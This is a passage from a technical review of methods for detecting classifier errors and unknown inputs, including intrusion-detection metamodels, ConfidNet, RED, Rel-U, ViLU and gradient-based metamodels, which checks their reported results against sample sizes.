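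The benefit must then come from imperfect learning. Many algorithms stop refining a model when further changes barely reduce the average loss, and learning to detect errors reduces it very little when errors are rare. Tran and colleagues say that performance improved but give no figures for the metamodel before rebalancing, so the size of the effect is unknown. Rebalancing also makes the output harder to read as a probability. An output of 0.61 corresponds to an error probability of 0.20 in the original data, but a user has to invert the formula to find this.

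*Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the same problem for image classifiers, but its method adds errors instead of discarding correct predictions. It alters correctly classified images until the classifier gets them wrong, then includes them in the training set as substitute errors. This keeps all the original data, but the substitutes may differ from the errors the classifier makes on unaltered images.

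### Errors on known traffic

The table gives the results for misclassification detection, with the detection rate at 5% false alarms under each AUROC:

| Dataset and measure | Margin | Entropy | Probabilities | SHAP | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017, AUROC | .895 | .895 | .923 | .925 | .923 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, detection rate | .401 | .400 | .509 | .536 | .516 |
| ACI-IoT-2023, AUROC | .911 | .911 | .924 | .924 | .926 |
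| ACI-IoT-2023, detection rate | .529 | .529 | .559 | .559 | .588 |

On CIC-IDS-2017, the SHAP metamodel catches about 54% of errors, and the margin catches 40%. The margin and the entropy are almost tied throughout. We would expect this if XGBoost usually divides nearly all the probability between two classes, because with only two classes both scores rank inputs in the same order.

Neither 2025 paper reports repeated training runs or error bars, but we can use the size of the test set to estimate how much of a gap could be due to chance. If the developers used all the available known traffic from CIC-IDS-2017 and about 3% of the predictions were wrong, the test set contained roughly 3,000 errors. The standard error of a detection rate near one half would then be about 0.01, far less than the gap of 0.135. The true uncertainty is larger because packets from the same attack resemble each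 other, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The gain on ACI-IoT-2023 may come from one or two packets. The detection rates of .529, .559 and .588 match 18/34, 19/34 and 20/34, which suggests that the test set had only 34 errors, or a multiple of 34. The class sizes also suggest a few dozen errors. Balanced known traffic would total about 53,000 packets, and the quarter used for the metamodels would be about 13,300. At an error rate of 1.7%, that quarter would contain about 230 errors, with a fifth of them, about 45, in the test set.

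If there were 34 errors, the information-gain metamodel would have caught two more than the margin did and one more than the other metamodels. The standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.03, twice the largest gap in the AUROC row. Comparing methods on the same packets removes some of that noise, but these results are still weak evidence that the metamodels are better on this dataset.

These results are even weaker evidence for choosing among the metamodels. Tran and colleagues conclude that the best one depends on the dataset, with SHAP ahead on CIC-IDS-2017 and information gain on ACI-IoT-2023. But information gain leads the probability metamodel, 0.588 to 0.559, although the two have the same information. On CIC-IDS-2017, SHAP's AUROC is only 0.002 above that of the other two.

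The per-class results suggest an explanation for the gain on CIC-IDS-2017, though nobody has tested it. In the accuracy experiment, ODXU correctly classified 90% of benign packets and 77% of packets from Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory, but more than 98% of packets in most other classes. Given the class sizes, roughly nine errors in ten involved benign or Heartbleed packets. If the errors in the uncertainty test were similarly concentrated, a metamodel with the 12 features could learn which feature values are typical of those packets. The margin gives them the same score as any other packets with the same probabilities.

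#### Precision when errors are rare

The five-to-one ratio also applies to the test set, so one in six known packets there is an error. This does not bias AUROC or the detection rate at 5% false alarms, as long as the developers discarded correct predictions at random. Precision, the share of flagged packets that are actually errors, does change. If a share π of predictions is wrong, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

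precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table applies the CIC-IDS-2017 results to 10,000 known packets, with f at 5%:

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Errors caught, SHAP | Errors caught, margin | False alarms, either method | Precision, SHAP | Precision, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six, as in the test | 893 | 668 | 417 | 68% | 62% |
| 3% | 161 | 120 | 485 | 25% | 20% |
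| 0.3% | 16 | 12 | 499 | 3% | 2% |

When 3% of predictions are wrong, three out of four packets that the SHAP metamodel flags are false alarms. Half of its flags would be correct if its false-alarm rate fell to 1.7% at the same detection rate, but a threshold strict enough to reach 1.7% would also catch fewer errors.

The flags can still be useful. Removing the flagged packets, about 6% of the total, reduces the error rate from 3.0% to 1.5% with SHAP and to 1.9% with the margin. Whether it is worth checking 646 packets to find 161 errors depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a missed error does.

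The 3% comes from a test in which the developers had removed most of the benign traffic. In traffic that is almost all benign, the per-class accuracies imply an error rate near 10% for the CIC-IDS-2017 classifier and near 1% for the ACI-IoT-2023 one. At a 10% error rate, the SHAP metamodel's precision would be 54%. To estimate how many flags will be worth checking, an operator needs to know the error rate on their own traffic.

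### Unknown attacks

To test open-set rejection, Tran and colleagues held out one kind of attack from each dataset. For CIC-IDS-2017 it was denial of service (DoS), which overwhelms a server so that it can't respond to ordinary users. For ACI-IoT-2023 it was Slowloris, a DoS attack that keeps many connections open by sending requests very slowly. They mixed the held-out packets with an equal number of packets of known classes from the metamodels' test set.

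| Dataset and measure | Margin | Entropy | Probabilities | SHAP | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017, AUROC | .710 | .723 | .728 | .745 | .725 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, detection rate | .212 | .212 | .145 | .145 | .142 |
| ACI-IoT-2023, AUROC | .916 | .919 | .921 | .938 | .921 |
| ACI-IoT-2023, detection rate | .435 | .462 | .489 | .590 | .469 |

On ACI-IoT-2023, SHAP has the highest AUROC (.938) and the highest detection rate (.590). On CIC-IDS-2017, its AUROC is .745, compared with .723 for entropy, but its detection rate for unknown packets is only .145, compared with .212 for both confidence and entropy. The other two metamodels do no better.

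Tran and colleagues state in their abstract that metamodels "consistently outperform score-based approaches on both datasets". This is true for AUROC, where metamodels outperform the better of the two scores in all 12 comparisons across both tasks and both datasets, though three times by only 0.002. Their detection rate is higher in nine of the 12. For unknown attacks in CIC-IDS-2017, it is about a third lower with all three metamodels. The paper discusses detection rates for unknown attacks only for ACI-IoT-2023. In September, Tran and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their results may differ with other datasets or tasks.

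The fall in the detection rate matters more to an operator than the rise in AUROC, because AUROC also includes thresholds that would flag a quarter or half of the known traffic.

#### Misclassified packets as false alarms

The test's composition could explain why the two measures disagree. The metamodels learned to flag packets that XGBoost misclassifies, but in this test those packets, about a sixth of the known ones, count as inputs to accept.

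Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 600 known packets wrong and 500 right. A detector ranks the 100 errors first, then all the unknown packets, then the 500 correct predictions. Each unknown packet ranks above 500 of the 600 known ones, so AUROC is 500/600, or 0.83. But a false-alarm rate of 5% allows only 30 false alarms, and the 30 highest-ranked packets are all errors, so the detection rate for unknown packets is zero.

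A cruder detector might rank a fifth of the unknown packets above all the known ones and scatter the rest at random among them. Its AUROC would be only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.60, yet at 5% false alarms it would catch 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%, of the unknown packets. A detector with a much higher AUROC can therefore catch far fewer unknown packets at a strict threshold.

The results loosely fit this explanation. On CIC-IDS-2017, the metamodels caught many more errors than the scores did, so they probably placed more misclassified packets near the top of the list. On ACI-IoT-2023, they caught only a few more, and their detection rate for unknown attacks did not fall. But two datasets can't establish a pattern, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

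Another possible cause is the similarity between DoS and distributed denial of service (DDoS), the same kind of attack launched from many machines at once. CIC-IDS-2017 includes DDoS, and ODXU classified its packets almost perfectly in the accuracy experiment. If DDoS remained among the known classes, the metamodels may have learned that predictions are reliable for packets whose 12 features resemble those of DDoS. An unknown DoS packet with similar features would then receive a low uncertainty score, even if XGBoost's probabilities indicated some uncertainty.

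Recomputing the detection rates without the misclassified packets would help decide between the two explanations. If the metamodels then detected at least as many unknown packets as the scores, that would support the false-alarm explanation. If they still detected fewer, the problem would be how they rank the unknown packets.

The answer also affects how much the low detection rates matter in practice. In a diagram by Tran and colleagues, ODXU treats every low-certainty packet as suspicious, whether it is misclassified or unknown. This corresponds to mixed-pool detection, in which flagging a misclassified packet is a success. The detector that ranked errors first, unknown packets second and correct predictions last would have a mixed-pool AUROC of 1, although it catches nothing in the open-set test. Neither 2025 paper reports a mixed-pool result.

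#### One held-out attack per dataset

SHAP's lead on unknown attacks is less likely to be noise than its lead on errors. Its AUROC is 0.017 above the next best metamodel's on both datasets, while the two metamodels with identical information never differ by more than 0.003. One possible explanation is that SHAP values for tree ensembles usually explain the predicted class's score before the softmax. Their sum then shows how large that score is, which the probabilities do not show. The Dirichlet metamodel's precision gives similar information. Tran and colleagues don't say which output they explained, and they did not test this explanation.

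The detection rate of .590 on ACI-IoT-2023 is uncertain. If the test set held about 200 known packets, as the 34 errors imply, a false-alarm rate of 5% allows about ten false alarms, so the threshold depends on how a few known packets rank.

Slowloris may also be an unusually easy attack to recognise. When it was one of the known classes, ODXU and both neural networks it was compared with classified all the Slowloris test packets correctly. The attack may not have been entirely unknown to ODXU either. For ACI-IoT-2023, the developers chose a version of ODXU that reuses the autoencoder trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset with about 21,000 Slowloris packets. If they used the same autoencoder in the uncertainty test, it had already learned to compress this kind of attack.

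The CIC-IDS-2017 results also cover mainly one attack tool. Tran and colleagues call the held-out class "DoS", but the dataset has four DoS classes. If they pooled all four without rebalancing, 97% of the packets came from the tool Hulk.

Results from Bizzarri and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can matter. Their system uses the same kind of encoder, but its XGBoost model learns to separate known from novel traffic with the help of other attacks as examples, so its AUROC figures are not comparable with those above. They held out three attacks from CIC-IDS-2017 in turn: two password-guessing attacks, SSH-Patator and FTP-Patator, and Infiltration. The table compares two versions of the encoder, one trained with only the clustering loss and one with only the classification loss:

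| Held-out attack | AUROC, clustering loss | AUROC, classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| SSH-Patator | .997 | .996 |
| FTP-Patator | .990 | .996 |
| Infiltration | .845 | .986 |

The clustering loss would have come out marginally ahead if SSH-Patator had been the only attack tested, but far behind if Infiltration had been. The comparison of metamodels with scores could be just as sensitive to the choice of attack. Holding out each of the other attacks in turn would be enough to test this.

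## Learning a correction to the classifier's own confidence

A metamodel that learns a trust score from scratch has to rediscover what the softmax score already expresses before it can add anything, which is hard when errors are few. Three published methods, ConfidNet, RED and Rel-U, instead build on the probabilities that the classifier already computes:

| Method | What it learns | Inputs | Labelled data |
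|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | the probability that the classifier gives to the true class | last hidden layer | the classifier's training set |
| RED | the gap between the maximum softmax probability and actual correctness | input features and class probabilities | the classifier's training and validation sets |
| Rel-U | a weight for each pair of classes | class probabilities | hundreds or a few thousand held-out examples |

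### ConfidNet and the true class probability

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) starts from the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, called the true class probability. This equals the maximum softmax probability when the prediction is right, and is the probability of a lower-ranked class when the prediction is wrong. A value above 1/2 means that the prediction is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, a value below 1/K means that it is wrong, because some other class must have a higher probability. Between these limits, the prediction may be right or wrong.

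Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so ConfidNet estimates this probability. It passes the activations h of the classifier's last hidden layer through five fully connected layers and returns a number ĉ(h) between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

(ĉ(h) − p̂_y)²

where p̂_y is the classifier's probability for the true class y. In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's earlier layers and train the copy together with ConfidNet. The classifier itself stays the same, but each image now has to pass through two full networks.

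The 2019 paper motivates the target with a CIFAR-10 plot in which the true class probability separates correct from incorrect predictions almost perfectly, while their softmax scores overlap. The plot is weak evidence for ConfidNet because computing the true class probability requires the label, and the label alone is enough to tell which predictions are correct.

#### Why it is a richer target than right or wrong

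The better argument for training on the true class probability is that it is a less noisy target than a record of whether the classifier was right. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are accurate and it returns (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). The right-or-wrong target is 1 for 60% of such inputs and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The true class probability is 0.60, 0.35 or 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so a network needs fewer examples to learn its average. The advantage is smaller for confident predictions. For (0.90, 0.10, 0), the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.24.

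The drawback is that ConfidNet learns an average that can differ from the probability that the prediction is correct. Under squared error, its ideal output is the mean of the target, Σₖ pₖ p̂ₖ, where pₖ is the actual probability of class k and p̂ₖ is the classifier's estimate. If the estimates are accurate, this equals Σₖ p̂ₖ², or 1 minus the Gini index, which can be computed without a second network. This score can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Classifier output (0.55, 0.45, 0) has an ideal score of 0.505, and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) has 0.44, although the first prediction is more likely to be wrong. Training on whether each prediction was right or wrong avoids this bias, so ConfidNet's richer target helps only when there are too few errors to learn from those labels directly.

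Corbière and colleagues tested this by training the same network to predict whether the classifier was right or wrong, using cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 0.454 for the softmax score, 0.479 with the right-or-wrong target and 0.499 with the true class probability as the target. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the corresponding values were 0.482, 0.500 and 0.507. The right-or-wrong target therefore achieved more than half of the gain over the softmax score on both datasets. The two versions differ in loss function as well as target, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference. A loss that rewards ranking correct predictions above errors did worse than the softmax score on CIFAR-10, at 0.440.

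#### When the classifier fits its training set

If a classifier labels every training image correctly, its true class probability equals its maximum softmax probability on all of them, so ConfidNet would learn to reproduce the softmax score. This target is better than a right-or-wrong one, which would be 1 for every image and give the network nothing to learn from, but it adds no information about errors. Even the softmax score would be hard to learn from these images, because such a classifier usually gives nearly all of them a probability close to 1.

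The usual remedy is to train on held-out images. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, compared the two choices, holding out 10% of the images. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Dataset and network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision-recall area, softmax | ConfidNet on training set | ConfidNet on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
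| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.473 | 0.597 | 0.382 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.361 | 0.455 | 0.319 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.462 | 0.486 | 0.432 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.530 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.738 |

ConfidNet beats the softmax score in every row when trained on the training set, but by at most 0.013 AUROC. When trained on held-out images, it does worse than the softmax score on both MNIST networks and on SVHN.

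The number of errors explains much of this. The MNIST classifiers are more than 97% accurate on both the training and held-out images, so a held-out tenth of the images contains only about a ninth as many errors as the rest. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is 95.56% on the training images and 65.96% on the held-out ones. If there are 45,000 training images and 5,000 held-out ones, they contain about 2,000 and 1,700 errors respectively. The two versions of ConfidNet perform almost equally well on this dataset. Corbière and colleagues expect training on held-out images to help when the classifier has low or medium accuracy, but they did not test this separately.

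The copied network also accounts for part of the gain. Without it, ConfidNet's area under the precision-recall curve on CIFAR-100 was 0.713 in the 2020 paper, the same as the softmax score's. In 2019, ConfidNet without the copy had been slightly better than the softmax score, at 0.727 against 0.720. ConfidNet's developers ran these tests themselves, and a later section covers independent ones.

### RED: predicting the gap

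RED (residual-based error detection) keeps the softmax score and learns a correction to add to it. In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) compute a residual for each labelled example. If c is the maximum softmax probability, the residual is 1 − c for a correct prediction and −c for a wrong one. The residual is therefore near zero for a confident correct prediction and near −1 for a confident error.

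A Gaussian process then predicts the residual of a new input from those of similar examples. RED measures similarity as the sum of two terms, one comparing the input features and one comparing the full vectors of class probabilities. Each term shrinks towards zero as the two inputs move apart. If the vector k holds the new input's similarities to the labelled examples, the matrix K holds the examples' similarities to each other, k₀ is the new input's similarity to itself, and r is the list of residuals, the prediction and its variance are

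r̄ = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

v = k₀ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here σ² allows for noise in the residuals and I is the identity matrix. The corrected score is c + r̄. On average, a residual equals the probability of being correct minus c, so a perfect correction would turn c into that probability, which gives the best possible ranking.

Suppose there are only two labelled examples, with no similarity to each other. Prediction A was wrong at 0.90, so its residual is −0.90, and prediction B was right at 0.80, so its residual is 0.20. Let σ² be 0.25 and let each input's similarity to itself be 1. The matrix K + σ²I then has 1.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the correction is (−0.90 k_A + 0.20 k_B) / 1.25. Three new predictions, all made at 0.85, come out as follows:

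| Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Correction | Corrected score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.56 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.06 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The softmax score is the same for all three inputs. RED gives the input that resembles a known error a much lower score than the others and leaves the unfamiliar input's score unchanged.

#### Results on 125 small datasets and on images

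Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 mostly small classification datasets from the UCI repository, using ten random splits of each. They report comparisons with the softmax score on 122 of them. RED's area under the precision-recall curve for errors was significantly higher on 87 datasets and never significantly lower. Its AUROC was significantly higher on 61 and significantly lower on one.

RED's advantage is smaller against stronger baselines. Trust Score divides an input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. Measured by area under the precision-recall curve, RED beat Trust Score on 53 datasets and lost to it on 16. When the base classifier averaged 100 predictions made with random units switched off, RED beat the entropy of that average on 54 datasets and tied with it on 68.

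On the CIFAR datasets, every method received the classifier's logits as input features. The table gives the precision-recall area for errors, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset and network | Softmax | Entropy | Trust Score | ConfidNet | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.488 | 0.481 | 0.512 | 0.483 | 0.525 |
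| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.734 |

RED leads in every row, but on CIFAR-100 its lead over entropy, which needs no second model, is only 0.004. The ConfidNet column does not fairly test the original design, which uses the last hidden layer instead of the logits.

Qiu and Miikkulainen also report that RED improved most on the softmax score where the classifier made very few errors. Some of these datasets average less than one misclassified example per run. When a test set contains a single error, ranking it first instead of second raises the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 1, so large gains on such datasets are weak evidence. If the classifier makes no errors on its training and validation data, every residual is positive and RED has nothing to learn from. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest reserving extra data that contains at least one error for this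 case.

### Rel-U: weighting pairs of classes

The softmax score, the entropy and the Gini index treat all classes alike. If a classifier often confuses cats with dogs but hardly ever confuses cats with ships, an output split between "cat" and "dog" should count as more doubtful than the same split between "cat" and "ship". Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learn such differences from the class probabilities alone. Their Rel-U score is

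s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ p̂ᵢ p̂ⱼ

where the weights dᵢⱼ are symmetric, never negative, and zero when i = j. If all the other weights are 1, the score is the Gini index.

Training chooses weights that make the average score high for errors and low for correct predictions. A limit on the overall size of the weights prevents them from growing without bound. The solution needs no iterative optimisation:

dᵢⱼ ∝ max(0, λ E₋[p̂ᵢ p̂ⱼ] − (1 − λ) E₊[p̂ᵢ p̂ⱼ])

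E₋ is an average over wrong predictions, E₊ is an average over correct ones, and λ sets the balance between them. A pair of classes gets a large weight if the classifier tends to assign both substantial probability when it is wrong.

Take λ = 0.5 and suppose a held-out set gives these averages:

| Pair | Average product, errors | Average product, correct | Half the difference | Weight, largest set to 1 |
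|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 |
| cat and ship | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| dog and ship | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 |

An output of 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog" scores 2 × 1 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42. With "ship" in place of "dog", the score is 2 × 0.125 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.05. Both outputs have the same maximum probability, entropy and Gini index.

Rel-U has two weaknesses in this example. It gives an even split between "dog" and "ship" a score of zero, the lowest possible uncertainty, because that pair's weight is zero. Its weights are also symmetric, so it gives the same score to 0.70 "cat", 0.30 "dog" as to 0.30 "cat", 0.70 "dog", even if the classifier errs far more often when it predicts "cat".

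#### How much the learned weights add

Dadalto and colleagues split the test images into a part for tuning the detectors and a part for evaluating them. The table converts their figures to detection rates at 5% false alarms, for networks with ordinary cross-entropy training:

| Dataset and network | Softmax | ODIN | Doctor | Rel-U | New network on hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.673 | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.627 |
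| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.549 | 0.583 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.216 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.742 | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.664 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.571 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.673 | 0.367 |

ODIN computes the softmax score after scaling the temperature and slightly altering the image, with both steps tuned on the labelled data. Doctor applies the same two steps to the Gini index. Rel-U also uses them, so only its lead over Doctor reflects the learned weights. That lead is 0.032 in the first row and 0.022 in the last, but at most 0.002 in the other two. ResNet-34 makes about 460 errors on the full CIFAR-10 test set, so the standard error of its detection rate is at least 0.016, and a lead of 0.002 there is too small to be meaningful. AUROC was about the same for all the methods.

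The paper's calibration experiment is less favourable to Rel-U. With the temperature at 1 and the image unaltered, Doctor detected slightly more errors than Rel-U on all four combinations in the table, and Rel-U was no better than the untuned softmax score on three of them. The learned weights mattered much more for a badly calibrated ImageNet classifier, where Rel-U detected 48% of errors and Doctor 24%. After the researchers recalibrated that classifier with a suitable temperature, the rates were 47% and 45%, so fitting a single number, the temperature, gave Doctor most of the advantage that the learned weights had given Rel-U.

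In the wider comparison, Rel-U beats the softmax score on 17 of 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. The three exceptions all use LogitNorm, which limits overconfidence by normalising the length of the logit vector during training. In one of them, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, Rel-U detected 35% of errors and the softmax score detected 42%. Doctor did equally badly there, so the problem seems to come from summing products of probabilities, not from the learned weights.

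### What the existing score protects against

A metamodel that doesn't start from the classifier's own confidence can do worse than that confidence alone, as the last column of the Rel-U table shows. Dadalto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to predict from the classifier's hidden representation whether its answer was right, using the same held-out images as Rel-U. The network had richer inputs than Rel-U but did worse than the untuned softmax score in every row.

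Qiu and Miikkulainen's baselines include a similar case, a standard Gaussian process that does not correct the softmax score. On the UCI datasets it ranked last of eight methods in precision-recall area, while RED ranked first and the softmax score second. On CIFAR-10 with the wide residual network, its area was only 0.064, probably chance level for that kind of classifier, compared with 0.525 for RED. Modelling the residual is not enough by itself, though. When Qiu and Miikkulainen replaced RED's Gaussian process with a linear model of the same residuals, RED did better than the linear version on 77 datasets and worse on none.

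RED corrects a score only when similar examples provide evidence for changing it. This protects RED when there are few errors, because most inputs keep nearly their original order and a mistaken correction affects only inputs close to the examples that caused it.

Rel-U has a weaker safeguard. Dadalto and colleagues use the Gini index instead if all the weights come out as zero, but not if the weights are merely noisy. CIFAR-100 has 4,950 pairs of classes to weight, while a classifier with 79% accuracy makes only about 210 errors on 1,000 held-out images. This may be why additional tuning data helped more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

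### Shifted data and unknown classes

RED's correction is zero far from the labelled examples. This safeguard becomes a weakness when inputs come from unknown classes, because an unfamiliar input with a high softmax score keeps that score. Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore use the variance v as a separate signal. The residuals do not appear in the formula for v and affect it only through the fitted settings, so v measures only how little an input resembles the labelled data.

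They added artificial inputs drawn from a normal distribution to the 125 UCI datasets. The variance detected these inputs significantly better than the softmax score on 101 datasets and worse on nine. It also beat RED's corrected score on 100. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with images of house numbers as the unknown inputs, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.863 for the variance and 0.830 for the softmax score. If the test used both complete test sets, random ordering would score about 0.72, because there are far more house numbers than CIFAR-10 images.

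In their main test of Rel-U on shifted data, Dadalto and colleagues learned the weights from clean CIFAR-10 images and used them to detect errors on images with 19 kinds of severe corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. The corruption reduced the classifiers' accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average. With 10% of the test images used for tuning, Rel-U's average AUROC was about 0.78 for ResNet-34, compared with 0.75 for Doctor. For DenseNet-121 the gain was only 0.01. Rel-U helped most with fog and some kinds of blur. On ResNet-34, its AUROC for fog was 0.81, compared with Doctor's 0.73, but both methods scored 0.60 with Gaussian noise. The tables for this experiment leave out the softmax score. A further test used CIFAR-100 images as unknowns, but the tuning data already included such images, so the test doesn't show whether weights learned from errors alone would detect them.

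To adapt a network trained on street scenes from a video game to label real photographs, Corbière and colleagues used a version of ConfidNet to choose which of the network's own predictions to retrain it on. They expected the change in images to make the learned confidence less reliable, so they added a training loss that makes the confidence maps for real images resemble those for game images. This raised the retrained network's accuracy, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 47.6% to 49.0%. A further change to the architecture raised it to 49.9%. At every acceptance rate, the predictions this final version selected contained fewer errors than those selected using the softmax score.

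### Right or wrong again, for vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and texts in the same vector space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and applies a softmax to the similarities. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) adds an error detector to such a model. The detector receives the image's vector, the vector of the predicted class, and a weighted average of all the class vectors, with weights that depend on the image. The weighted average lets the detector take account of classes similar to the predicted one, such as another breed of dog.

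A simple product of the first two inputs would give the similarity that CLIP computes for its predicted class, which is the softmax score before normalisation. ViLU includes this score as a special case, but unlike RED, it does not add a correction to it. Lafon and colleagues criticise Rel-U as too simple to capture fine distinctions, and methods such as ConfidNet for using only the image. They report that existing methods struggled to beat the maximum probability, while ViLU consistently beat it on image classification and caption matching.

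They also disagree with Corbière and colleagues about the best training target. They trained ViLU to predict whether the classifier was right or wrong, with extra weight on errors, and found that this worked better than predicting the classifier's loss. Corbière and colleagues' target, the true class probability, is a function of the cross-entropy loss, p̂_y = exp(−loss), so the two findings appear to conflict. One possible reason is that the CLIP model had not been trained on the datasets it was classifying. Without training labels to fit, it probably made enough errors for the detector to learn from them directly.

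## Training a metamodel with and without examples of unknown classes

Judging by the tests on held-out attacks, a metamodel that learns only from errors on known classes may rank inputs from unknown classes badly. One remedy is to add such inputs to its training data. A metamodel that learns to separate them from known inputs estimates the likelihood ratio needed for open-set rejection, but the estimate may be wrong for kinds of unknown input that were not in the training data.

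### Gradients as features

*Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) tests the same white-box metamodel, whose signals are gradients, with and without examples of unknown classes. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss shows how each weight should change to make the correct label more probable. A new input has no label, so Oberdiek and colleagues use the predicted class ŷ instead, with the loss −ln p_ŷ. A large gradient means that the network's weights would have to change a lot to make the predicted class certain.

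The gradient has one entry per weight, far too many for a metamodel, so each layer's gradient is reduced to seven statistics: the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean norm, the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and two measures of the distribution's shape, skewness and kurtosis. The classifier has three convolutional layers and an output layer, so the metamodel receives about 30 numbers, including the entropy of the classifier's output.

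In the output layer, the gradient has a simple form. If h is the vector of activations entering that layer, the gradient for the weights of class k is p_k h, or (p_k − 1)h for the predicted class. The absolute values sum to

2(1 − p_ŷ) × Σⱼ |hⱼ|

When the predicted class ŷ is used as the label, the L1 norm of the last layer's weight gradient is 2(1 − p_ŷ) times the sum of the absolute activations entering that layer, where p_ŷ is the maximum softmax probability. For the output (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and absolute activations that sum to 10, the norm is 8. The more confident output (0.90, 0.10, 0) gives the same norm if the absolute activations sum to 40. Backpropagation computes the gradients of earlier layers from the same differences, p_ŷ − 1 for the predicted class and p_k for each other class k, so these gradients also shrink towards zero as p_ŷ approaches 1. A very confident error therefore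 tends to produce small gradients in every layer, as well as a high softmax score.

### Digits alone, and digits with a few other images

Oberdiek and colleagues trained the base classifier on 60,000 handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection and the metamodels on another 20,000, then tested on 200,000 more. They repeated this with ten random splits. Their tests on unknown inputs leave out misclassified digits, which makes the task easier. Hendrycks and Gimpel seem to have done the same.

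The table gives AUROC for detectors trained only on digits. "Lasso" is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

| Detector | Misclassified digits | EMNIST letters | CIFAR-10 photographs | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.978 | 0.876 | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Entropy | 0.977 | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.935 |
| Euclidean norm of the gradient | 0.978 | 0.873 | 0.983 | 0.911 |
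| Metamodel, lasso | 0.978 | 0.893 | 0.992 | 0.939 |
| Metamodel, logistic regression without penalty | 0.948 | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.894 |

No metamodel detects errors better than the softmax score. For detecting letters, however, the lasso beats the softmax score by 0.017 and entropy by 0.009, each with a standard error of about 0.002. The letters come from the same collection as the digits, so their column is the best test of detecting new classes rather than new kinds of image. The version without a penalty overfits even with just 30 features.

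Oberdiek and colleagues trained a small neural network as the metamodel. They added 200 images from each of up to three unknown sources to its training data and labelled these images as errors. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and notMNIST contains letters in printed fonts.

| Test inputs to flag | Softmax | Entropy | Metamodel, digits only | Metamodel, with uniform noise | Metamodel, with uniform noise, CIFAR-10 and Omniglot |
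|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified digits | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.946 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| Omniglot | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| notMNIST | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.859 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.812 | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| Normal noise | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.561 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Uniform noise | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| All five unknown sources | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.806 | 0.955 | 0.966 |

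Adding 600 unknown images to the training data raised the AUROC for unknowns from 0.806 to 0.966. Much of this rise reflects how poor the digits-only network was. It did worse than entropy in every row, although entropy was one of its inputs, while the lasso, trained on the same digits, had reached 0.992 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding unknowns also raised the AUROC for errors from 0.946 to 0.967, perhaps because a digit classifier makes few errors to learn from, but the softmax score was still better at 0.978.

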